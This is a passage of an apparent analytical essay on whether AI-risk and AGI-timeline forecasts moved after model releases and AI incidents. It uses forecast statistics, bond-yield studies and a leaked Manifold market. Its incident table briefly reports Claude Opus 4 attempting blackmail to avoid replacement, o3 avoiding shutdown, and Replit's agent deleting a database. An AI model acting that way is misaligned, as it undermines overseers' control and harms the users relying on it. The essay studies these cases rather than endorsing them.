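Clustering by event uses the four averages in the table instead. They vary widely, so the standard error is 0.07 and the effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. With four events, the effect would need to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to pass a two-sided 5% test. The researcher has therefore learned very little about incidents in general, though a lot about how people responded to incident A.

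Three very anxious members who raise all their forecasts after every incident could produce a result that is consistent across events but depends on those three people. To account for this, the researcher clusters by person, averaging each person's changes first and then checking how much the 50 averages vary.

It is possible to do both at once:

variance = variance clustered by person + variance clustered by event − variance clustered by person and event together.

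The last term removes the variation among one person's answers around one incident, which the first two terms both include. With as few as four events, this calculation is unreliable and a permutation test is safer.

Clustering by person across sites requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult because people often use different names. Clustering by event avoids this problem by combining all the changes around an incident into one number. It then doesn't matter whether five markets moved because of one trader, traders copying each other or a popular post. Two events on the same day, such as the launches of GPT-4 and the first Claude, should also count as one.

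### New forecasters or changed minds?

The composition effect is a particular risk with AI forecasts because the news that might change forecasters' minds also attracts new forecasters. People who join Metaculus in the week of a frightening story probably differ from its typical members.

Individual forecast histories make it possible to separate the two. For a simple average,

total change = change among those who stayed + share of newcomers × (newcomers' average − stayers' new average) − share of leavers × (leavers' average − stayers' old average).

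Suppose a question has 100 forecasters. Eighty stay and raise their average forecast from 10% to 11%. The other 20, whose average was 6%, withdraw, and 40 newcomers arrive with an average of 20%.

| Part of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| People who stayed | 11 − 10 | +1.0 |
| Newcomers | 40/120 × (20 − 11) | +3.0 |
| People who left | −20/100 × (6 − 10) | +0.8 |
| Total | 14.0 − 9.2 | +4.8 |

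The average rose by more than half, but only about a fifth of the rise came from people changing their minds. The community prediction is a median, so its changes don't divide as neatly, but a researcher can recalculate it using only members who forecast both before and after the event.

Manifold is easier to study in one way, because traders can see who made each bet. Every bet moves the price, so a researcher can divide the total change in log-odds exactly among the people who traded. For Metaculus, a researcher would probably need the site to supply anonymized forecast histories for individual users.

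Metaculus timelines for AGI shortened in 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues put the median date at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. People who have plotted the record disagree about when the steepest part of the drop began. On one reading, the date drifted later through 2021 and began falling sharply that December. On another, it dropped suddenly in early 2022 and then stayed fairly flat. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that follows the same forecasters through this period, so we don't know how much of the drop came from newcomers who already expected AGI soon. The timelines may still be good evidence of what Metaculus members believed in each year, but they are weaker evidence that a particular piece of news persuaded anyone.

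### The market on the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. Ten days before CAIS published the statement, someone opened a Manifold market on whether such a statement would appear. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, by a member of Manifold's team who interviewed several of the traders, describes what happened.

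On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper, who already knew that a statement was being prepared, created markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would come out by the end of May, June or July. The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no reason to expect a statement quickly bid it down to 10%. On the first day only one person, Firstuserhere, was buying Yes. Bets of about 300 mana ($3) were enough to make the price jump, and other traders pushed it back down each time.

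Quinesweeper began buying Yes the next day. Some users suspected inside information, while others feared that the creator would buy Yes shares and then declare the answer Yes regardless of what happened. Until Manifold promised to correct a false resolution, the price partly reflected how much people trusted a creator they didn't know.

CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because an early leak might weaken the statement's effect. Quinesweeper sold their Yes shares and the price dipped, although the statement had become no less likely. Quinesweeper also removed the market from public listings and asked Manifold to delete it. Manifold declined but suggested quieter steps, such as hiding comments that might leak information. Quinesweeper hid some comments and changed their username. Other users found this so odd that they shared the link more widely.

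Around 23 May the trader Hyperion saw the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two other users. All three bought Yes heavily. Their trades relied on a single source, though they would have looked like three informed buyers to anyone watching the price. Firstuserhere, who at first had only a suspicion, recognised some of the buyers as former colleagues and got them to confirm the date. Hyperion later wrote that "many AI markets on Manifold are heavily insider traded".

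The insiders then made the price harder to interpret. Several agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheap shares. Hyperion's group filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the price was high only because people found it funny. Another trader, Mira, profited from the swings by offering to buy No at around 60% and Yes at around 40%, which helped keep the price near the middle. Several people knew the answer, and some of them deliberately kept the price near 50%, a level that normally suggests nobody knows.

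Even Jack, the site's top trader, misread the market. He was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he saw the suspected insiders paying higher prices in the June and July markets and concluded that the date of the statement was uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of a statement by the end of the month at 55%. He bet on No for May and Yes for the later months, and lost a sizeable amount. He later judged that the June and July prices had been reasonable and the May price too low.

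Near the end, Mira spoke privately to Firstuserhere and then put more than 150,000 mana, or about $1,500, on Yes. At 10:06 a.m. UK time on 30 May, the AI researcher Katja Grace made her first trade in the market and raised the price from 59% to 92%. She had signed the statement earlier and had heard a rumour of the release time, so she stayed up refreshing the web page and bet as soon as the statement appeared. CAIS announced it on Twitter at 10:30.

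The last jump therefore came from a newcomer to the market who had known about the statement for some time. Her trade would look like the clearest reaction in a study of how forecasters changed their minds on 30 May.

A researcher would also have trouble dating the event.

| Time in May 2023 | Who could know |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Quinesweeper knew that a statement was coming |
| About 23 May | Hyperion and two others knew the text, the signatories and the date |
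| 30 May, by 10:06 | Anyone who opened the web page |
| 30 May, 10:30 | Anyone who followed CAIS on Twitter |

By the time Grace traded, the price had made more than half of its climb from 10% to 92%, measured in log-odds. At a price of 59%, the surprise formula of Snowberg and colleagues implies that publication itself could produce only 41% of the statement's full effect. But no single percentage describes everyone's expectations, because Hyperion's group was close to certain while most newspaper readers had never heard of the statement. A study of catastrophe forecasts should use the forecasters' own expectations, and some forecasters may have been signatories or friends of signatories.

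The market was about whether a statement would appear, so its price doesn't show whether anyone became more afraid of AI. The price does help in choosing an event window for the catastrophe questions. A window that starts on 29 May misses almost all of the leak, whereas a 31-day window centred on 30 May starts on 15 May, five days before the market opened.

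## Did forecasts move when new models were released?

The best evidence is about AI timelines rather than catastrophes. Andrews and Farboodi measured how Metaculus's median forecast date for the first general AI changed around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. It moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13, a split that could easily be due to chance.

### Seventeen earlier, thirteen later

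Each change covers the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, about six weeks. The median moved every time, so there were no ties. If the median were equally likely to rise or fall around each release, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 would occur about 58% of the time. The split would have had to be at least 21 to 9 for that figure to fall below 5%.

Many of these windows cover the same days, so the releases are not independent in the way coin tosses are. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, xAI launched Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. If the median moved earlier around one of these, it very probably did so around the other two, so the three releases are closer to one toss than to three. Only about 13 of the 30 releases can be chosen so that none of their windows overlap. With 13 tosses, a split would need to be at least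 11 to 2 to look convincing.

The even split doesn't rule out a real effect either. If releases brought the date forward 65% of the time, the count would reach 21 only about 36% of the time, even with 30 separate windows. Counting directions also ignores the size of each move. A large move after GPT-4 and a tiny one after Grok 1.5 each count once, so forecasters could have reacted strongly to a few important models and still produced a nearly even split.

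An even chance may not be the right baseline. Suppose forecasters think that general AI is equally likely to arrive in each coming year. The median then always stays the same distance away, so it moves six weeks later during six weeks without news. Andrews and Farboodi would class that window as bad news about AI progress, although nothing had happened. By contrast, Metaculus timelines were shortening in 2023, so the median might well have moved earlier in a window picked at random that year.

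Comparing the 17 with the count around placebo dates from the same years would deal with both problems. Andrews and Farboodi sort releases by the forecast shifts but run their placebo tests on bond yields, the subject of their study. Their paper doesn't show that the Metaculus date moved more around releases than at other times.

Sarma and colleagues write more confidently that prediction markets have often updated rapidly toward shorter timelines after major releases, but they cite another review for this and don't test it. The claim could be true of a handful of famous models, but it describes releases in general poorly, because forecasts moved the other way after 13 out of 30.

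### Human-level AI before 2040

The Metaculus question on human-level AI before 2040 has been open since 2016 and has more forecasters than the general-AI question, which has over 1,900. Andrews and Farboodi looked at how forecasts on the 2040 question moved around the same 30 releases.

| Metaculus date for general AI | Releases | Human-level forecast rose | Fell | Unchanged | Average change (points) |
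|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved earlier | 17 | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 |
| Moved later | 13 | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 |

This forecast rose in ten of the twelve cases where it moved. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so at first sight this is stronger evidence of a reaction than the 17–13 split.

Most of the rise came very early, however. By autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95%, so it could rise by less than five more points. The averages in the table add up to about 29 points across all 30 releases, and Andrews and Farboodi say that releases in 2022 and 2023 account for almost all the difference between the two groups. Only four release dates on their list fall before autumn 2023: ChatGPT, Google's Bard, GPT-4 (with the first Claude) and Claude 2. If those four account for nearly all of the 29 points, the forecast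 rose by roughly seven points around each, on average.

The four windows cover about half the days between early November 2022 and late September 2023, so a forecast that climbed steadily through that period would have made about half of its rise inside them without anyone reacting to a particular model. The actual forecast had also risen steeply between January and June 2022, before any of the 30 releases. ChatGPT may well have moved it again, since the second steep climb began after that launch. The averages don't show how much of the climb would have happened without the releases.

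Forecasts on other questions might have had more room to move, but far fewer people made them. By June 2026 only 344 people had forecast the time from weak general AI to superintelligence, and 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by 30%. Andrews and Farboodi considered both samples too small to rely on.

### Better models, later dates

In early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was mid-2030. Sarma and colleagues report that it was about 2033 in early 2026. The forecast moved about three years later during a year that included 16 of the 30 model release dates.

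Measured ability rose over the same period. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can finish alone half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a person. This length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours, which was above the trend. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro scored 37%.

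Part of the explanation is that a year went by. Manifold's prices make this easier to see. In early 2025 traders there gave a 14% chance to general AI before 2026 and 47% to general AI before 2028. If 2025 passes without it and nobody learns anything else, the second forecast should fall to

(47 − 14) ÷ (100 − 14) = 38%.

That is a fall of nine points without any bad news, or about one point per six-week window. On Metaculus, the passage of time would account for about one of the three years, under the simple assumption that every year is equally likely.

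The question's robotics requirement may explain some of the rest. In early 2025 the knowledge requirement, an average of 90% on the MMLU benchmark, was nearly met, as GPT-4o had scored 88.7%. The robotics requirement was much further from being met. A new chatbot can be far better at programming than the last one and still do very little to speed the arrival of a single system that also has the required physical skills.

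Forecasters may also have expected faster progress than they got. Anyone who had assumed very fast progress in 2025 could see fast progress and still move their forecast date later.

### Do the shifts contain any information?

Changes in the Metaculus date correlate with bond yields, at least over short windows, which we wouldn't expect if the date were moving randomly.

Yields on US government bonds fell around the 30 releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Andrews and Farboodi found that the fall was concentrated in the 17 releases where the Metaculus date had moved earlier. After correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.7% for those 17 and 98% for the other 13.

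Separate p-values don't show that the two groups differ, so the rank correlation is more useful. The correlation between the forecast shifts and the changes in 20-year Treasury yields, measured over 15 trading days on either side of each release, was 0.59. Yields therefore tended to fall most around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward the most. The correlation was similar for ten-year inflation-protected bonds (0.61) and weak for one-year Treasuries (0.20), which makes some sense if the news was about the distant future.

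Over 30 trading days on either side of a release, the correlation for 20-year Treasuries drops from 0.59 to 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 30 releases. The longer window's extra noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop. At a correlation of 0.59, forecast shifts account for 35% (0.59²) of the variation in yields, and the other 65% is noise. If doubling the window only doubled the noise, the share would fall to 35 ÷ (35 + 130), or 21%, and the correlation to about 0.46. The actual correlation is well below that, though with so few releases the gap could be luck.

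The overlapping windows are a problem here too. Two models launched a day apart will have almost the same forecast shift and almost the same change in yields, whether or not AI has anything to do with either. With about 13 separate windows, a correlation of 0.59 would have a p-value of around 3%, before any correction for the number of bonds tested. That is still suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the corrected 0.3% for the whole set of bonds.

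Even a solid correlation would show only that forecasters and investors had responded to some of the same news during those six weeks. That news might have been a leak, a rival's announcement or a change in the economy rather than the releases.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren's bond study covered 47 models, 23 of which were open, meaning anyone could download and modify them. Relative to trend, 30-year bond yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The pooled effect across all 47 was close to zero.

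The Metaculus date for general AI shifted in much the same way around releases of open and closed models. The open models were on average further behind the best available, so if forecasters were judging each model on its merits, we would expect open releases to bring the date forward less.

Release timing could explain why the forecast shifts look alike. Meta released Llama 2 a week after Anthropic released Claude 2. Mistral's Mixtral came out five days after Google's first Gemini, and Llama 3.3 came out the day after o1. OpenAI released its open model, gpt-oss, two days before GPT-5. The windows for each pair cover nearly the same six weeks, so the shifts would be similar even if forecasters had paid attention to only one of the two models.

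Björkegren also split the 47 models by whether the forecast date for general AI had moved earlier or later, and found no consistent difference in how yields responded. This can be reconciled with the earlier result, because nearly all the models in the 30-release study were closed. If a shift toward earlier dates goes with falling yields around closed models and rising yields around open ones, the effects would cancel out in a mixed sample. His estimates point slightly in that direction, though he calls them extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek releases to their own list, the pattern kept its direction but became less significant.

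The forecast shifts therefore seem to say something about closed releases, and much less about releases in general.

### What bond prices imply about disaster

Bond yields can also reflect expectations of catastrophe. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect to be very rich soon, and less saving means higher interest rates. Fears of extinction and hopes of enormous growth should therefore both push yields up, but yields fell around the 30 releases.

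Andrews and Farboodi use a simple economic model to work out how large a change in beliefs could produce that fall. One possibility is that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, where extreme means either disaster or an economy so productive that savings no longer matter. Over 30 releases, this comes to 2.9 points. Taken literally, this means that investors in 2022 thought the yearly chance was at least 2.9%, or about 26% over a decade, and then lowered their estimate as stronger AI arrived. That is hard to believe, but the alternative within the model, that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, isn't much more plausible.

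Changing fears of disaster can't fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. A lower chance of extinction should raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds by the same proportion, because both would be useless to their owners after extinction. But the ratio between the two prices changed for bonds with more than about nine years to run, which points to another cause, such as lower expected inflation.

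Several explanations for the lower yields don't involve catastrophe. AI may enrich people who save most of their income, and their savings then push yields down. Faster growth might also make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't change much. If lower yields meant less fear, the results for open models would imply that new releases of models such as Llama and Qwen made investors either more afraid of catastrophe or more hopeful about limitless wealth. Both would affect bond prices in the same way, so bond prices are a poor substitute for forecasts about catastrophe.

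### Catastrophe forecasts on either side of five releases

Five releases stand out as tests for the catastrophe questions: GPT-4, GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and DeepSeek's R1. For o1, Andrews and Farboodi use the preview on 12 September 2024, while Björkegren uses the full release on 5 December. OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, but people were already quoting its test scores at the start of the year, so any window around the launch would miss much of the news.

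The dated readings of the catastrophe questions are months apart. The table matches them to the releases that fell in between.

| Releases in between | Forecast | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 3.06% (June 2022) | 6.16% (September 2023) | +0.73 |
| o1 (full release) | AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 37% (October 2024) | 40% (early 2025) | +0.13 |
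| o1 (full release) | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | 25% (October 2024) | 25% (early 2025) | 0 |
| o1 (full release) | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% (October 2024) | 7% (early 2025) | about +2.0 |
| o3, GPT-5 | AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | 80% (early 2025) | 80% (October 2025) | 0 |
| o3, GPT-5 | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | 25% (early 2025) | 40% (October 2025) | +0.69 |
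| o3, GPT-5 | AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 40% (early 2025) | 28% (apparently later in 2025) | −0.54 |

The table has no separate row for R1 because the forecasts recorded in early 2025 could date from just before or just after its release that January.

The forecasts didn't all move in the same direction. Around o1's release, one was flat, one rose slightly and one rose sharply. The sharp rise is the least reliable, because its starting value was rounded to 1%. The last two forecasts in the table moved in opposite directions during 2025. General alarm about o3 or GPT-5 should have raised both, unless fears of war or disease rose even faster.

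None of these intervals isolates the effect of a single release. Seven of the 30 listed dates fell between March and September 2025, including GPT-5's, and counting o3 brings the total to eight. The doubling in the first row took place over fifteen months in which ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama all came out. There was also a great deal of public argument about AI risk in those months, including the CAIS statement, and it may have contributed as much to the rise as the models did.

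A regular series of medians for the catastrophe questions, like the Metaculus series for general AI that the bond studies used, would show whether those forecasts moved in the week of GPT-4's release or in some other week. Even then, only a very large reaction to a single release would stand out from the noise. GPT-4's effect on bonds is also hard to isolate, because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the launch.

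### Why GPT-4 reassured some forecasters

A small panel gives a closer view of one release, because its members explained why they changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that began within weeks of GPT-4's launch. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics tried to understand one another. The worried group were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

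| Group | Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Sceptical (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

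Three people are a tiny sample, and people aren't always right about why they changed their minds. The panel also started after GPT-4 came out, so the 25% already included any alarm at the model. If someone went from 15% to 25% in March and down to 20% in May, the panel would show only the drop. This may reconcile the panel's fall with the doubling on Metaculus, which covers a much longer period and different people.

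Still, the three answers affect how to read a flat forecast. If a release makes some forecasters more afraid of AI and others more hopeful about regulation, the median can stay the same while nearly everyone changes their mind. The two reactions may also come at different times, because a forecaster can judge a model's abilities in its first week but may need a month or two to see whether governments respond. Changes measured over a short window would then reflect the fear but not the reassurance.

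The panel's results are also a reason to expect small reactions to most releases. Members looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the risk by 2100. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy turned out to be weak cruxes. Both groups already thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. If a new model had convinced both groups that powerful AI was certain, and nothing else had changed, the concerned group's risk estimate would have risen only from 20% to about 23% (20 ÷ 0.88), and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%.

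A release could still worry forecasters by making powerful AI seem closer, which would leave less time to prepare. This would matter most to the sceptics, whose median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments about AI, but they said a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of stronger models went by without such a demonstration. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that settling one of the best questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty.

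If learning the answer to a question chosen for its importance would change people's forecasts so little, the launch of another chatbot should usually change them less, unless it comes with evidence of the behaviour the sceptics said they were waiting for.

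## Did forecasts move when AI systems caused harm or misbehaved?

Nobody can yet say whether the AI incidents of 2023–2025 moved catastrophe forecasts, because most of the known recorded forecasts are months apart. The forecasts recorded closest together come from a Manifold market on AI accidents. Its prices were the same before and after three well-known cases of misbehaviour, but people traded so little that they may not have been paying attention.

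### Eight incidents

The list below covers general-purpose chatbots and AI agents, so it leaves out driverless cars and deepfakes. An incident qualifies if the AI allegedly hurt someone, helped an attacker or behaved in a way its developer didn't want, and if major newspapers reported it within about a week. Misbehaviour in tests counts too. Each incident is dated by its first prominent report, so the two lawsuits appear months after the deaths that led to them. The last column gives the date of the nearest release on Andrews and Farboodi's list of 30.

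| Date | Incident | Nearest release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | The New York Times publishes a conversation in which Bing's chatbot tells a reporter to leave his wife | Bard, 8 trading days earlier |
| 22 October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | o1-preview, 28 trading days earlier |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a test | Claude 4, same day |
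| About 24 May 2025 | Researchers report that OpenAI's o3 avoided a shutdown in a test | Claude 4, two days earlier |
| 8 July 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok posts antisemitic messages on X | Grok 4, one day later |
| 18 July 2025 | A user reports that Replit's coding agent deleted his company's database | Grok 4, 7 trading days earlier |
| 26 August 2025 | Parents sue OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son | GPT-5, 13 trading days earlier |
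| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic reports that spies used Claude to run a hacking campaign | GPT-5.1, one day earlier |

The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* reports that in the blackmail test, the testers gave Claude made-up emails about a plan to replace it and an affair involving the engineer in charge. When they asked what should happen next, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer. Under the definitions in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, a test result like this is a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI disaster has to disrupt a community or a society and test its capacity to cope, and none of the eight did that.

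These incidents are among the best known, and a systematic search would find more. The list probably favours cases that alarmed people, so a study using it would be more likely to find a false effect than one using a complete list.

### Readings before and after

| Incident | Forecast | Last reading before | First reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 3.06% (June 2022) | 6.16% (September 2023) |
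| Character.AI lawsuit | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032 | 25% (October 2024) | 25% (22 December 2024) |
| Claude Opus 4, o3 and Grok | AI incident causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of losses by the end of 2025 | 15% (7 April 2025) | 15% (12 July 2025) |
| Replit | As above | 15% (12 July 2025) | 15% (22 July 2025) |
| OpenAI lawsuit | As above | 15% (22 July 2025) | 8% (30 October 2025) |
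| Espionage campaign | As above | 8% (30 October 2025) | None |

The readings around the Bing episode are from eight months before and seven months after it, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 released in between, so we can't isolate Bing's effect. Microsoft had responded to the episode by limiting the length of conversations. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's launch, a Metaculus member opened a narrower question, *Will OpenAI limit interactions with GPT-4 on ChatGPT due to model misbehavior* (2023). The 97 forecasters ended at 1%, and the answer was No. They didn't expect a repeat of Bing by the end of May, though the 1% may date from the question's last days, when little time was left.

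There is better data for the Character.AI lawsuit. Samotsvety quoted the 25% for the 1,000-death question in a document dated 22 October 2024, the day of the lawsuit. Two months later, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* still showed 25%, with 36 forecasters. Forecasters may not have reacted to the lawsuit, or hardly any of them may have revisited the question. One suicide is also far short of the 1,000 deaths that the question requires.

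The same question had risen to 40% on Metaculus by October 2025, after five more of the incidents. Twelve of the 30 listed release dates also fell in that period, and five new forecasters could have caused the whole rise.

The best record for the incidents of May to July 2025 is Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which has a separate price for each year from 2025 to 2030. All six prices were the same on 12 July as on 7 April, although in between Anthropic published the blackmail results, researchers reported on o3 and Grok praised Hitler. The market's total trading volume rose from 3,843 mana in April to 3,945 in July, an increase of about a tenth of what the site offered a new user to start trading.

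If the risk was spread evenly over the rest of 2025, the 15% price for that year should have dropped to about 9% by 22 July because time was passing. It stayed at 15%, which in a busy market would have meant that traders thought the danger was growing, but here probably means that nobody lowered the price. A copy of the Manifold page from 22 July shows the same prices and total as the one from 12 July, so either nobody traded in the days around the Replit incident or the page was out of date.

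By 30 October, people on Manifold had traded another 1,123 mana and some prices had moved. The last column below shows what the prices would have been if traders had learned nothing after 22 July except that no qualifying accident had happened.

| Accident by the end of | 22 July 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Expected from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 27% |
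| 2027 | 45% | 45% | 39% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% | 48% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% | 68% |

The prices for 2025 and 2026 fell about as much as they should have. The price for 2029 rose by seven points when it should have fallen by five. Alarm at the OpenAI lawsuit, or at something else in those three months, could explain the rise. So could a trader smoothing out an odd gap in the July prices, which implied only a 2% chance that the first such accident would come in 2029 and a 16% chance that it would come in 2030. The market had gained just one trader since July.

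The conditional forecasts fell, whereas we'd expect them to rise if incidents had frightened people. Tamay's question on whether AI will be the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurs, was at 30% in a copy from 25 March 2025 and at 25% in June 2026. Six of the eight incidents happened between those dates. The follow-up question, on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, fell from 45% with 241 forecasters to 30% with 329 by June 2026, according to Metaculus.

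New forecasters could explain both falls. The first question gained 84 people after March 2025. If they were the last to forecast, they held about 88% of the weight in the June 2026 figure, and the earlier 384 held only about 12%. The follow-up forecast could also have fallen because incidents led people to imagine more AI catastrophes that kill a fifth of humanity. That would lower the share that kill nearly everyone, even if their estimate of the total risk had gone up.

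### Half the incidents came within two days of a release

Even with a daily record of forecasts, we couldn't tell from the dates whether any increase in worry came from these 2025 incidents or from new models, because the two came within days of each other. Anthropic published the blackmail results with Claude 4, and the report on o3 followed two days later. Grok's posts appeared a day before xAI launched Grok 4. The espionage report came out on 13 November, the day after GPT-5.1 and five days before Gemini 3 Pro.

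In 2025, 241 of the 250 trading days on the New York Stock Exchange (96%) fell within 15 trading days of a release on Andrews and Farboodi's list. The other nine were 2, 3 and 6 January, 29 August, 2–5 September and 21 October. The lawsuit against OpenAI fell three days outside the longest gap, which ran from 29 August to 5 September. Adding open models to the list, as Björkegren does, increases the overlap.

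Accidents don't leak in advance as releases do, so a researcher could count an incident as overlapping with a release only if it happened on release day or in the 15 trading days after. This reduces the share of 2025 near a release to 66%, or 165 trading days. Grok's posts would then no longer count as overlapping with Grok 4, but people were already expecting the new model that week, so the overlap would remain in practice.

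A regression can separate the effects of incidents and model releases if the time between them varies enough. The Replit incident and the OpenAI lawsuit help because they came seven and thirteen trading days after a release, but the four incidents that came within two days of a release help very little.

Of the eight incidents, only the Character.AI lawsuit came more than 15 trading days from any release on the list. But that same day, Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. Andrews and Farboodi don't count it as a major release, though someone who expects danger to come from AI agents might.

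### Separating ability from danger

Another way to distinguish the effects of incidents from those of releases is to look at which forecasts moved. The chance of a catastrophe that only advanced AI could cause is the chance that advanced AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes one.

A release should mainly affect the first factor because it shows how fast AI is improving, while an incident should mainly affect the second because it shows how AI behaves and how well people control it. In the made-up cases below, forecasters start at 0.60 for the first factor and 0.05 for the second.

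| News | P(advanced AI) | P(catastrophe given advanced AI) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| A company releases a stronger model that behaves well | 0.75 | 0.04 | 3.0% |
| An ordinary chatbot does something alarming | 0.60 | 0.06 | 3.6% |
| An AI does something alarming that nobody knew it could do | 0.66 | 0.06 | 4.0% |
| An alarming incident leads to laws that delay advanced AI | 0.50 | 0.06 | 3.0% |

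The catastrophe forecast is 3% in three of the five rows, but in two of those, forecasters have changed their minds about both factors. After the release of the well-behaved model, the first factor rises from 0.60 to 0.75, an increase of 0.22 in its logarithm, and the logarithm of the second falls by the same amount. Someone who tracked only the catastrophe question would miss these two large shifts, which would show up in a timeline question and a question conditional on advanced AI.

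Some forecasters multiply the probability of advanced AI by the probability that it would cause a catastrophe. One member of Samotsvety gave about 0.4 to superintelligence within ten years and about 0.7 to AI killing a million people if that happened, which makes 28%. No incident could push this person's forecast above 40%, because the second probability can't exceed 1. A release that raised the first from 0.4 to 0.6 would take the total to 42%. For someone who thinks advanced AI is nearly certain but probably safe, incidents could change the forecast far more than releases could.

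Finding real questions that match the two factors is harder. The Metaculus date for general AI is a reasonable guide to the first. The closest match for the second is the question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but it had only 70 forecasters on Metaculus in October 2024 and doesn't cover lesser catastrophes. The older question on whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs has many more forecasters. It isn't a substitute, because its forecast can rise when AI is expected sooner and fall during a war scare.

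A release can also change the second factor without changing anyone's view of how dangerous AI is. In early 2025, Metaculus members expected general AI to pose a much higher existential risk if it came soon.

| General AI arrives | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 29% |
| 2040–2060 | 12% |
| 2060–2100 | 8% |

Suppose forecasters respond to a release by moving ten percentage points of their probability for general AI's arrival from the 2030s to the years before 2030. Their total risk rises by 0.10 × (50 − 29), or 2.1 points, even if all four figures in the table stay the same. On a question about the risk after general AI, whenever it arrives, this rise would make AI look more dangerous. To see whether an incident had changed how dangerous forecasters think AI is, a researcher would need to follow the risk for one arrival period, such as 2030–2040.

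### Good reasons not to move

A forecaster can study an incident carefully and still have little to change. Many people who forecast AI catastrophes expected misbehaviour before it happened. Suppose someone gives 5% to an AI catastrophe. She thinks that an episode like Grok's has a 90% chance of happening this year if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 70% chance if it isn't. When the episode happens, her forecast becomes

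(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 6.3%.

If the year had passed without one, it would have been

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 1.7%.

The incident raised her forecast from 5% to 6.3%, a smaller change than a quiet year would have caused. That rise is about the smallest that a study of ten incidents with 31-day windows could reliably detect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey suggests that forecasters expect AI to cause harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050, compared with 35% for the general public. Under the surprise formula of Snowberg and colleagues, the first such disaster would have 38% of its full effect on experts and 65% on the public, because each group had already partly expected it. The public should therefore react nearly twice as strongly as experts, even if a completely unexpected disaster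 would affect both groups equally. Forecasters' reactions are thus a poor guide to how much a serious accident would alarm everyone else.

The experts expected such an accident eventually, but probably not soon. They put a one-in-four chance on it happening by 2031 if it happened at all, or about 16% overall. An accident next year would come earlier than they expected. It should sharply move forecasts with near deadlines, even if forecasts about 2100 don't change.

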